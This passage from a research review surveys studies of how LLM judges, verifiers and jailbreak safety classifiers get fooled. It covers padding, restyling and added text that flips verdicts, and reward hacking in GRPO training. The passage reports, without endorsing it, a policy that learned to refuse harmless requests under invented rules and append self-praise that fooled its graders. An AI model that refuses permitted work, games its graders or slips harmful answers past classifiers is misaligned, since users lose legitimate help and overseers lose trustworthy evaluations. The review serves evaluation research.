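Attacks succeeded about as often against the fine-tuned group as against the general-purpose group, but they raised the fine-tuned group's scores by about twice as much. The most robust evaluator also differed by measure, since JudgeLM-13B had the lowest attack success rate of the ten evaluators, while GPT-4o had the smallest corrected rise in scores.

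The success rates look alarming partly because any corrected rise counts as a success, however small. GPT-5's score moved in the attacker's favour on more than four-fifths of the answers, but by little more than a point on average. A poor answer that goes from 2 to 3 is still unlikely to pass a quality filter. But even a small rise could matter in reinforcement learning, because a policy learns from differences between rewards.

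Success rates also varied widely between attacks. JudgeLM-13B had the best average, but attack success rates against it ranged from 26.67% to 95.83%. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which have stronger reasoning, were not consistently harder to fool. One attack succeeded against gpt-oss-120b 99.72% of the time and raised its scores by an average of 8.6 points.

The failure rate also depended on the task. Across three attacks and four evaluators, the evaluators failed to prefer the reference in 74.0% of comparisons for code summaries and 69.6% for text summaries, but only about 30% for logic, mathematics or professional knowledge. A summary can be good in several ways, so an evaluator has no single fact to check it against. Evaluators still differed widely on mathematics, where the failure rate was 6.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 60.0% for Mistral-7B.

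Li and colleagues also tested two versions of a commercial evaluator run by Alibaba Cloud. On the one flawed answer they describe, several ready-made attacks barely changed the scores. They then used the returned scores to guide a search and padded the result with irrelevant text. The first version of the evaluator gave the answer an overall score between about 4 and 8 out of 10, depending on the amount of padding. One example can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that an evaluator can resist ready-made attacks without being robust to an attacker who adapts.

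### Swapped answers and small edits

Two further studies changed the input in ways that don't favour any answer. The first, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compares several fine-tuned evaluators with their own base models, which RobustJudge does not do. Its test, SAGE, uses 650 questions with six answers each. An evaluator compares all 15 pairs of answers to a question in both orders. SAGE measures how often swapping the order changes the verdict, and how many of the 30 verdicts would have to change to form a consistent ranking. Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, for example, is inconsistent.

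In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, one model wrote all six answers, so they were closer in quality. The table gives the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts.

| Fine-tuned evaluator | Easy, base model → fine-tuned | Hard, base model → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus-3B | 53.0% → 24.5% | 68.7% → 49.0% |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 53.0% → 51.5% | 68.7% → 75.7% |
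| M-Prometheus-7B | 42.9% → 21.3% | 81.5% → 52.8% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 42.9% → 36.9% | 81.5% → 64.3% |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 39.9% → 36.8% | 76.5% → 59.2% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% → 12.5% | 57.3% → 44.0% |

All six improved on the easy version, and five improved on the hard one. Skywork-Critic was the most consistent. On the hard version, an average of 6.6 of its verdicts had to change to make its ranking coherent, instead of 8.9, but it still gave inconsistent verdicts on 44% of the pairs.

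An evaluator that chose between the two answers at random would be inconsistent half the time, and one that always picked whichever answer came first would be inconsistent every time. The base models' rates of 57% to 82% on the hard version therefore suggest a strong preference for one position, though frequent ties in only one of the two orders could also contribute. Much of the improvement probably came from weakening that preference. This is useful, but someone who submits an answer usually can't exploit the preference because they can't choose the answer's position.

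Feng and colleagues offer some evidence that consistency and robustness go together. Across 13 general-purpose models, inconsistency on the easy version correlated strongly (0.80) with errors on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better. But more capable models may simply do better on both tests, so the correlation doesn't show that making a given model more consistent would also make it harder to fool.

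Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, fine-tuned a much smaller evaluator, ModernBERT, to predict which of two long answers people preferred. ModernBERT is a language model often used for classification, and it was right about 65% of the time. They then used programs to search for small edits that would change its verdict. Altering individual characters changed the verdict on 25% of the 1,416 test items, and swapping words for synonyms changed it on 15.6%. The programs targeted verdicts that had been correct, so the character edits alone would cut ModernBERT's accuracy from about 65% to 40%.

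Jahan and colleagues gave the same edited answers to GPT-4o, which they had not fine-tuned for the task. Its accuracy fell by 10.67% in relative terms after the character edits (from 69.4% to about 62%) and by 2.64% after the synonym swaps. This comparison favors GPT-4o over the fine-tuned ModernBERT, because the programs chose the edits for their effect on ModernBERT. Some changed verdicts may also be reasonable, since misspellings make an answer slightly worse. An evaluator that is right only 65% of the time probably also had many close verdicts before the edits.

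### Does fine-tuning on clean answers help?

The evidence that fine-tuning helps comes mainly from comparisons with a known base model. Multi-sub accepted far fewer contentless responses than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and most of the evaluators in SAGE became more consistent. Omni-Judge may be another example. Its prompt uses Llama 3's chat format, so it probably began as a model from that family. Its average false positive rate was 14.3%, while both Llama 3 models in the test averaged above 75%. A plausible reason for the improvement is that thousands of labelled examples teach a verifier to compare the submitted result with the reference, and a response with no result fails that comparison even if nothing like it appeared in training.

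However, Huang, Zeng and colleagues improved a verifier's accuracy on clean answers without making it resistant to meaningless ones, and the fine-tuned evaluators in RobustJudge did no better than the general-purpose ones. For every fine-tuned evaluator with detailed results, at least one manipulation also worked far better than that evaluator's average suggests. Fine-tuning on clean answers often seems to help against crude manipulation, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular evaluator will be robust. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the evaluators differ in other ways.

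One difference is the base model. According to *JudgeBench* (2024), JudgeLM was fine-tuned from Vicuna and Auto-J from Llama 2. RobustJudge compares evaluators like these with newer general-purpose models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. If the older base models were easier to fool, fine-tuning could have made them more robust and still produced the near-tie in success rates. It could equally have made no difference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had no untuned model with the same architecture for comparison.

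The training data differ too, and SAGE shows how much this can matter. M-Prometheus-3B and JudgeLRM-3B both started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, but on hard pairs M-Prometheus-3B was more consistent than that model and JudgeLRM-3B was less consistent. Feng and colleagues attribute the decline to biases in JudgeLRM-3B's training data, but the model was trained with reinforcement learning, so the training method could also be responsible. "Clean" training data may also not be entirely clean. Multi-sub's prompt describes the response it receives as only the final step of a solution. If some of those steps contained no result and the teacher marked them NO, Multi-sub's training data already included examples similar to the contentless responses in the test.

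Multi-sub's 1.1% and JudgeLM-13B's 62.26% also come from different tasks and don't measure the same thing, so the gap between them doesn't show that verifiers are more robust than evaluators that give scores. Multi-sub had to decide whether a response matched a reference answer, so an empty response should have been easy to reject. The evaluators in RobustJudge had to score translations and summaries, where a poor answer can still deserve some credit and a small undeserved increase in score counts as a successful attack.

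## Do fine-tuned safety classifiers hold up?

A safety classifier takes a request and a chat model's answer and labels the answer harmful or safe. When the classifier is used as a filter, a miss is worse than a false alarm, because a miss lets a harmful answer reach the user, while a false alarm only blocks a harmless one. Safety papers treat "harmful" as the positive label, so their false positives are false alarms. An adversarial answer here is a harmful one whose presentation causes the classifier to label it safe.

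Researchers also use these classifiers to score jailbreaks, attempts to make a chat model produce something it should refuse. The attack success rate in a jailbreak paper is the share of attempts that the evaluator flags as harmful, so it describes attacks on the chat model, not on the evaluator. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on such testing in *What Counts as Attack Success?* A classifier decided what counted as harmful in 39 of them, and people did in 13. False alarms matter as much as misses here, since both change the published rate.

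### What the classifiers learned from

"Clean" describes the training data of some of these classifiers better than others. In *Llama Guard* (2023), Inan, Upasani and colleagues built the original classifier's dataset by taking prompts from an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness and having a Llama model write both cooperative and refusing answers. Meta's in-house red team labelled the 13,997 examples, and about three-quarters of them were used for training. The paper doesn't describe any answers written to mislead a classifier. Llama Guard 3, the version used in most later tests, adds training data for more languages and for tool use. Meta warns in the model card, *Llama Guard 3 8B* (2024), that adversarial attacks could bypass it.

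Google trained ShieldGemma on 10,500 mostly synthetic examples, about half of them prompts without answers, with labels from three human raters. Zeng, Liu and colleagues call the data adversarial in *ShieldGemma* (2024), but by this they mean prompts likely to draw out harmful content.

The training set in *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with 86,759 items, of which 37,976 include an answer. Nearly half of the synthetic prompts with answers are jailbreaks, but most of the answers are ordinary refusals or compliance. The exceptions are about 2,300 answers, half of them refusals, that GPT-4 wrote to resemble the kinds of answer an early version of WildGuard had mislabelled, such as those that comply but add caveats or warnings.

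The HarmBench classifier came closest to learning from adversarial answers. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) trained it for *HarmBench*, a jailbreak benchmark, over 15 rounds. In each round, a group of chat models wrote 10,000 to 15,000 answers, including partial ones, ones with warnings, and ones that opened with a refusal and then complied. GPT-4 labelled the answers, and the researchers added to the training set those that the classifier had labelled differently. On a test set of answers that refused and then complied, the finished classifier was correct 95.7% of the time, compared with 50.8% for the original Llama Guard. On ordinary validation data, the HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time.

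### Restyled and padded answers

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested all four classifiers on 100 human-labelled answers, half of them harmful. Another language model rewrote each answer as a bulleted list, a news report or a story. A human annotator then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels and matched those labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had barely changed the correct verdicts.

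The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% when they read like stories. This rise of 24 percentage points, or 12 answers out of 50, was the largest in the test. Llama Guard 3 missed no more harmful answers when they read like stories, but its false alarms rose from 12% to 18%. Bulleted lists made little difference to any of the classifiers.

Eiras and colleagues also added text to the answers themselves, leaving the harmful content in place. The table gives the share of harmful answers each classifier missed.

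| Classifier | Original | Story style | Added message to the classifier | Harmless text after | Harmless text before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 12% | 24% | 12% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 50% | 28% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 6% | 8% | 28% |

WildGuard was the most accurate classifier on the original answers, at 93%, but it labeled all 100 answers safe when enough harmless text was added around them. The jailbreak prompts in its training data did not prevent this, probably because they contain disguised requests rather than disguised answers. ShieldGemma missed half of the harmful answers even without manipulation. Its six harm types don't include misinformation or cybercrime, which HarmBench covers, so some of those misses may be due to its narrower definition of harm.

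The HarmBench classifier held up best under manipulation, as its training would suggest, but its miss rate rose to 94% when Eiras and colleagues made the added text much longer. Training data can't be the whole explanation, since Llama Guard 3 also held up fairly well and Meta describes no comparable training for it.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three small general-purpose models that were given only a grading prompt. Gao took harmful answers that each evaluator had correctly flagged and added harmless framing to them in four ways. At least one framing reversed the verdict on 3.4% of the answers the classifier had flagged, compared with 57% to 100% for the prompted models. Two annotators checked 80 of the reversed cases and, after settling five disagreements, judged all 80 still harmful.

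The classifier was much weaker against an attacker with access to its parameters. A short automated search that used the parameters to choose the added text reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. The commercial evaluator that Li and colleagues tested also resisted ready-made manipulation better than it resisted a search.

Newer evaluators vary just as much. *Style Over Substance* (2026) tested eight of them with nine kinds of added text, and most barely changed their verdicts. But Llama Guard 4 missed 12.3% of harmful answers after one kind of framing. The same framing had no effect on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, another dedicated safety model.

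### Answers produced by attacks

In the tests above, the experimenters edited the answers on purpose. An attack on a chat model can also produce answers that a classifier finds hard to judge, even if the attacker never thought about the classifier. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, studied three ways in which such answers differ from the data on which developers validate their classifiers:

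- Attack shift: the attack distorts the chat model's output, sometimes into unusual or barely coherent text.
- Model shift: the answers come from a chat model with a different style.
- Data shift: some kinds of harm are harder to recognise than others, as subtle propaganda is harder than explicit violence.

Schwinn and colleagues ran five attack methods, including asking directly, against four open models on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. People labelled 6,642 of the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more counted as harmful. Schwinn and colleagues then balanced the data so that each combination of attack and model had equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. They tested four evaluators on it, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3.

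The evaluators' overall accuracies were mostly between 51% and 59% on balanced data, where guessing would score 50%. The effect of one shift also depended on the others. On answers to direct requests, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% when the answers came from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% when they came from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Changing the threshold for "harmful" would not have helped much. For the evaluator JailJudge, the chance that a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than a harmless one was between 48% and 64%, depending on the attack.

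A classifier agreed with people 93% of the time in one study and did little better than a coin flip in another, probably largely because of how Schwinn and colleagues chose the answers to label. To save effort, they labelled only answers that another fine-tuned evaluator, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and meant that StrongREJECT had misclassified every harmless answer that remained. If 90% of all answers are obvious and a classifier labels them all correctly, its overall accuracy is 95.5% even if it gets only 55% of the rest right.

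Two other results support this explanation. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3 agreed with two human raters on 92 of 97 answers, and all five errors were false alarms. Wan and colleagues ran eight evaluators on 1,040 answers from attacked models, and all eight agreed on 928. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 answers that a human annotator considered harmful. The coin-flip result thus fairly describes accuracy on the contested answers, which often determine whether an attack appears to work.

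### Why repeated attempts add up the errors

Many jailbreak studies count a request as a success if the evaluator flags any of the answers to it. An attack called Best-of-N makes small random changes to the request and tries again, up to 10,000 times in this study. If the evaluator gives a false alarm on a share F of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in N attempts is:

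1 − (1 − F)^N

With F at 0.1%, an error rate that few validation sets could even detect, the chance grows like this:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% |

A chat model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on almost every request. In practice, the apparent failure rate would grow more slowly because errors are not independent, with some requests producing far more false alarms than others. Still, in one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate before they corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

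Some attacks use an evaluator's scores to guide their search, which makes them more likely to exploit its errors. Mazeika and colleagues anticipated this and supplied a second classifier for use inside attacks, so that the main one could stay independent. The two are only partly independent, since the main classifier shared 26 of the second classifier's 51 errors on the human-labelled validation set.

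Schwinn and colleagues propose several remedies, including collecting several flagged answers for each request before counting it as a success. Of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged and people labelled, 1,437 (22%) were actually harmful. If that rate held for every request, ten flagged answers would have a 92% chance of including at least one harmful answer. The remedy fails for requests where the chat model never complies, because every flagged answer is then a false alarm.

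They also suggest multiplying the attack success rate by the evaluator's precision, the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. This corrects for false alarms but not for harmful answers the evaluator misses, and their labels can't show how many StrongREJECT missed.

Their other two remedies are new datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the evaluators were most accurate, which raises average accuracy from below 60% to 70%. Some of that gain comes automatically from selecting the requests that were easiest to judge, and the benchmark can't measure safety on the hard ones it leaves out. JudgeStressTest collects 971 answers that at most one of the evaluators judged correctly, so that developers can test new classifiers on them. A vote among existing evaluators is a poor substitute because they tend to make the same mistakes. When all the others were wrong about an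 answer, the remaining evaluator was usually wrong too.

### What the errors do to a published attack success rate

False alarms make an attack look stronger and a chat model look less safe, while misses do the reverse. If h is the true share of harmful answers, R is the evaluator's recall (the share of harmful answers it flags) and F is its false alarm rate, then:

reported rate = R × h + F × (1 − h)

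Gao's comparison shows that results can differ widely. It used 596 answers from the HarmBench validation set, and the reported figures imply that people had labelled 270 of them (45.3%) as harmful. The last two columns below are calculated from Gao's precision and recall.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall | Reported rate | Reported rate × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 52.9% | 44.1% |
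| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36.2% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3.0% | 2.7% |

The same answers would give an attack success rate of 53% or 3%, depending on the evaluator. Multiplying by precision brings the classifier's figure close to the true rate but moves the prompted models' figures further from it, because their main error is missing harmful answers. Dividing by recall as well would correct all four figures.

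The comparison favours the dedicated classifier because its developers used this validation set to monitor its training. Gao also used small models and did not tune their prompts. Larger prompted models can do much better. In Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues' *JailbreakBench* (2024), GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B agreed with human labels more than 90% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the HarmBench classifier. That test deliberately included harmless answers that resemble harmful ones.

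Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are, so precision measured on one dataset can't be used to correct the attack success rate on another. Gao's results imply that the HarmBench classifier gave false alarms on about 16% of harmless answers. If only 5% of answers were harmful, a classifier with the same error rates would report an attack success rate of 20%, and its precision would be 24% instead of 83.5%. Multiplying the reported 20% by the old precision would give 17%, still more than three times the true rate. Gao therefore recommends measuring precision and recall on a labelled sample of the same data.

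Error rates can also change between datasets. On Wan and colleagues' data, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 harmful answers and gave 6 false alarms, so it understated the attack success rate, whereas it would have overstated it on Gao's data. Llama Guard 3 missed 3 of the 48 and gave 20 false alarms. One annotator labeled the answers, and some of the disagreement with those labels was about what counts as harm, such as whether an obviously absurd fake news story is harmful.

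An evaluator that flags harmful answers more often than harmless ones can still rank chat models in the wrong order if its recall or false alarm rate varies between them. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 harmful answers from Llama-2 but only 10 of 26 from Llama-3, mostly because it did not flag Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation. It therefore reported attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while the human labels gave 4.2% and 5.0%. Neither difference between the models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons, but a paper that used only this classifier could have presented Llama-3 as the safer model.

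## What happens when a model is trained against the evaluator?

Unlike an error in a benchmark, which distorts a published score, an evaluator's error in reinforcement learning changes the model, because the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the evaluator wrongly accepts an answer that the policy almost never gives, that answer can become the policy's usual one within a few hundred training steps.

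### How a rare error becomes the usual answer

Most research on this problem uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works as follows:

1. Sample: the policy writes several answers to the same question, often eight.
2. Grade: the evaluator gives each answer a reward.
3. Reinforce: the algorithm computes each answer's advantage, then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.
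4. Repeat: the changed policy answers the next questions.

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

GRPO reinforces an answer most strongly when it is rewarded and the rest of its group is not, even if the evaluator was wrong to accept it. Suppose a question is too hard for the policy, and seven of its eight answers get a reward of 0, but the evaluator accepts the eighth, which is empty, and gives it a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the empty answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others have −0.4. On an easier question where four of the eight answers are rewarded, each of those four has an advantage of only 1.

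A simplified model shows how this adds up. The verifier is the one from the earlier example, which accepts an empty answer 90% of the time and rewards genuine attempts 59% of the time. The policy starts with one empty answer in 10,000. Each step multiplies the share of each kind of answer by e^(0.1 × its average reward), then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Step | Empty answers | Answers rewarded | Questions really solved |
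|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 59.1% | 59.9% |
| 200 | 4.7% | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| 300 | 52% | 75.2% | 28.7% |
| 400 | 96% | 88.8% | 2.4% |

The reward barely changes for the first 200 steps, then climbs quickly. A developer who watched only the reward would think that training was going well. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward hacking as raising the reward while degrading or bypassing the intended goal, so detecting it requires a second, more trusted grader.

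In this model, the empty answer becomes more common only because it earns more reward than a genuine attempt. If the verifier accepted it only 50% of the time, it would disappear. But a real policy can behave differently on different questions, so an exploit that earns less than a genuine attempt on average can still earn more on the questions the policy can't solve.

The starting share of empty answers also matters. If it were 1%, empty answers would become the majority after about 150 steps instead of 300. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with a reward that came from program tests instead of a language model. Models learned reward hacking when as little as 1% of the supervised fine-tuning data contained examples of it, and the behaviour resurfaced during later reinforcement learning.

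Developers can penalize the model for moving away from its starting policy, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. If the penalty has weight λ, the best possible policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. In the example above, the odds of an empty answer would rise by a factor of 22 with λ = 0.1, 493 with λ = 0.05 and about 243,000 with λ = 0.025. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially in this way as the penalty weakens.

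A strong enough penalty would stop the takeover, but it would also stop the policy from learning much. Liu and colleagues tried four weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning evaluator, and every policy still hacked the reward. (GRPO rescales rewards, so these weights aren't comparable with λ in the example.)

### The run that exposed contentless answers

Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem in a training run where Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct supplied yes-or-no rewards. The policy learned to write only the kind of phrase that normally introduces a solution. As its answers shrank, its KL divergence from the starting policy surged, which did not happen in a run that did not collapse. Nobody had fine-tuned that evaluator for grading, so the collapse is not evidence about evaluators fine-tuned on clean answers.

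The false positive rates that Zhao and colleagues measured afterwards help explain why the policy settled there. Qwen2.5-72B answered YES to the most successful phrase 82% of the time across the five test sets. That rate is well above the model's average for contentless responses and higher than many policies could score by trying to solve the problems.

### Similar agreement, different policies

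Liu and colleagues tested whether an evaluator's agreement with trusted labels predicts what happens when a policy trains on its scores. They used gpt-oss-120b as a "gold standard" to label the 164,000 training examples and grade the finished policies. A policy that scored well with its own evaluator but not with the gold standard had therefore learned to write answers that the two graded differently.

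The evaluators were fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning evaluators learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning evaluators, which had at most 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold standard's written reasoning and scores. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, using a reward of 1 − (score − gold score)²/81, so an evaluator that gave a 6 when the gold standard gave a 9 received a reward of 0.89.

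These evaluators were trained on ordinary answers from a pool of language models, so they are clean-trained in the sense used here. Fine-tuning greatly increased their agreement with the gold standard on 738 new examples. The non-reasoning 14B evaluator improved from 41.7 to 87.8 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on instructions that the evaluators had not seen. The table shows the evaluators' agreement alongside the gold standard's assessment of the resulting policies.

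| Fine-tuned evaluator | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a marking guide for each question | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold standard | 86.0 | Fell after early gains |
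| 8B, very brief reasoning | 79.9 | Fell after early gains |

An evaluator's agreement with the gold standard didn't predict whether training against it would produce good policies. The 4B reasoning evaluator agreed with the gold standard slightly less than the 14B non-reasoning one did, yet the gold standard scored the policies trained against it far higher. Marking guides written by the gold standard raised the 14B evaluator's agreement above that of both reasoning evaluators but didn't prevent reward hacking.

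Most policies trained on non-reasoning evaluators eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own evaluator while their gold-standard scores collapsed. Larger evaluators delayed the collapse and let gold-standard scores peak higher, but none prevented it, not even the 14B evaluator when the policies were much smaller than it.

With the reasoning evaluators, the gold-standard scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The curve looks like the one in the simplified model and had a similar cause.

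### Answers that also fooled the gold standard

Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies had not become better at their tasks. In the more than 100 outputs they examined from the Llama policy trained against the 4B reasoning evaluator, the policy always used the same strategy. It refused a harmless request, such as one for an essay about good habits, and invented a rule that forbade exactly that request. It also marked a false end to its answer and added an assessment that praised the refusal. The gold standard gave the answer in their printed example a 9.

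Liu and colleagues had already added safeguards to the evaluators' prompt after seeing manipulative outputs in preliminary experiments. They marked where the answer began and ended, and instructed the evaluator to look for content written to gain a high score and to treat any such answer as very poor. They later rewrote the prompt to target this strategy and put rules into the system instructions, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

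The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that compares each answer with one from a baseline model. The benchmark used a different evaluator, GPT-4.1, and different requests. On creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, just above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts, and the policies trained from the two Qwen models scored lower.

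A second Llama policy, trained on an evaluator that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. One of its methods was to invent extra requirements that its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's and penalize the other answer for missing them. GPT-4.1 and the other models on this leaderboard date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how the strongest current evaluators would grade such answers.

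The reasoning evaluators probably produced these policies because they had copied the gold standard's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool them could also fool the gold standard. The evaluators that learned to reason without imitating the gold standard support this explanation, since their policies fooled only the evaluators used in training. Reasoning helped policies earn higher gold-standard scores, but those scores no longer measured quality. In this experiment, every clean-trained evaluator in the table led to reward hacking that fooled either the training evaluator alone or the gold standard as well.

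### Are verifiers fine-tuned for accuracy easier to hack?

Hacking is easier to see in mathematics because each question has a known answer. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on such questions in a study first released as *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*. A program first checked each answer using fixed rules. It almost never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected many correct ones written in an unexpected form, such as 45° when the reference was π/4. A model-based verifier then reviewed the rejected answers and could accept correct ones the program had missed, but it could also accept wrong ones.

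To detect hacking, GPT-4o, whose grades had closely matched those of human graders in a separate test, graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The table gives the policies' benchmark accuracy after training on three datasets. The first two columns show average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks, and the third shows accuracy on a test of advanced science questions.

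| Second verifier | DeepScaleR | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 58.7% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 57.3% | Not tested | Not tested |
| The same model, fine-tuned | 55.6% | 55.5% | 35.9% |
| General-Verifier | 57.0% | 60.6% | 45.0% |

Huang, Zeng and colleagues had fine-tuned the 1.5B model on about 20,000 examples of its own reasoning, keeping only those whose verdicts matched GPT-4o's. This made it more accurate on clean answers, but policies trained against it still hacked it on all three datasets. The reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades after about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, 400 on Skywork-OR1 and 200 on WebInstruct-Verified. The mathematics figures come from each run's best checkpoint, so they understate the eventual damage. On WebInstruct-Verified, the policy finished slightly below the 36.4% it had scored before training.

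The policy learned to exploit the verifier by outputting either a single symbol or a long stretch of meaningless text. In one example, the verifier's written reasoning treated a lone symbol as a set containing the reference answer, which the policy had not given, and concluded that the symbol and the reference answer were equivalent.

The same model without fine-tuning was not hacked on DeepScaleR, which suggests that training for accuracy made it easier to exploit. A separate test of 13 kinds of manipulation also suggests this, since the average attack success rate rose from 12.3% before fine-tuning to 18.8% afterwards. But for meaningless text, which the policy later used, the rate fell from 20.8% to 10.6%.

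Some of the difference may come from the prompts. In the accuracy tests, the base model's prompt left out the question and included an instruction to reject nonsensical answers, while the fine-tuned version's prompt included the question but no such instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that leaving out the question greatly reduced false positives. If Huang, Zeng and colleagues also used these prompts during reinforcement learning, the base model had two advantages unrelated to its training.

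Fine-tuning for accuracy may have made one verifier easier to hack, but it doesn't have this effect on every verifier. General-Verifier showed no sign of being hacked on any of the three datasets. xVerify-3B, which outputs a verdict without written reasoning, had an average attack success rate of 0.4%. When a policy was trained against xVerify-3B for 550 steps, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's grades.

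### Five collapses out of five

General-Verifier did much worse in a later experiment in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025). It was the only source of reward in five runs on competition mathematics, and all five collapsed. About half of the 8,000 answers in each run were false positives, far more than the 200 that the paper set as the threshold for a collapse. Many of the policy's solutions stopped before reaching a result. The verifier then produced an answer in its own reasoning and approved the solution, much as the 1.5B verifier had done with the lone symbol.

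This happened even though General-Verifier had looked like the most robust of the ten evaluators that Li, Wu and Liu tested with strings made to fool evaluators. It accepted the strings on fewer than 4% of questions in each of four datasets. Li, Wu and Liu had found the strings using other models, and the strings did not include unfinished solutions.

The policy may explain the different outcomes in the two studies. In their main experiments, Li, Wu and Liu used a policy with 0.5 billion parameters, which solved less than a fifth of the problems. Such a policy gets so little reward from genuine attempts that even an unreliable exploit gets more. Huang, Zeng and colleagues used a policy 14 times larger. Their verifier also received only the extracted final answer, so it had no half-finished solution to complete.

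Chance also affects whether training collapses. Li, Wu and Liu trained the same small policy on rewards from Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose model with a grading prompt, and repeated each experiment ten times with different random seeds. Five of the ten runs collapsed on the competition problems and three of the ten on GSM8K, but none collapsed with a hardened version of the evaluator. False positives on GSM8K ranged from 25 to 5,629 per run. Empty answers made up 88% of the false positives across both datasets.

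A single healthy run is therefore weak evidence that an evaluator is safe to train on. If half of all runs collapse, a single run will look healthy 50% of the time, and three runs will all look healthy 12.5% of the time. Huang, Zeng and colleagues report one run for each combination of verifier and dataset. Five collapses in five runs are more informative, because that would happen less than 5% of the time if the true collapse rate were under 55%.

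An exploit also affects training only if the policy might write it. Omni-Judge, another fine-tuned verifier, accepted at least one of Li, Wu and Liu's strings on more than 96% of questions in each of three mathematics sets. But the small policy did not collapse when trained on Omni-Judge's rewards, because it never produced the kind of text that fools that verifier. Someone who knew about the weakness could still exploit it.

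### Fine-tuned and prompted evaluators

The results so far come from both fine-tuned evaluators and general-purpose models with a grading prompt. The table separates them.

| Evaluator | Fine-tuned to grade | Study | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | No | Zhao and colleagues | One reported collapse |
| Qwen3-30B, 0.5B policy | No | Li, Wu and Liu | 8 of 20 runs collapsed |
| Qwen3-30B, 7B policy | No | Li, Wu and Liu | 96 to 191 false positives in each of 3 runs |
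| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | No | Huang, Zeng and colleagues | No hacking on one dataset |
| The same model, fine-tuned | Yes | Huang, Zeng and colleagues | Hacked on all three datasets |
| General-Verifier, after a rule-based check | Yes | Huang, Zeng and colleagues | No hacking on three datasets |
| General-Verifier alone | Yes | Li, Wu and Liu | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |
| xVerify-3B, after a rule-based check | Yes | Huang, Zeng and colleagues | No hacking on one dataset |
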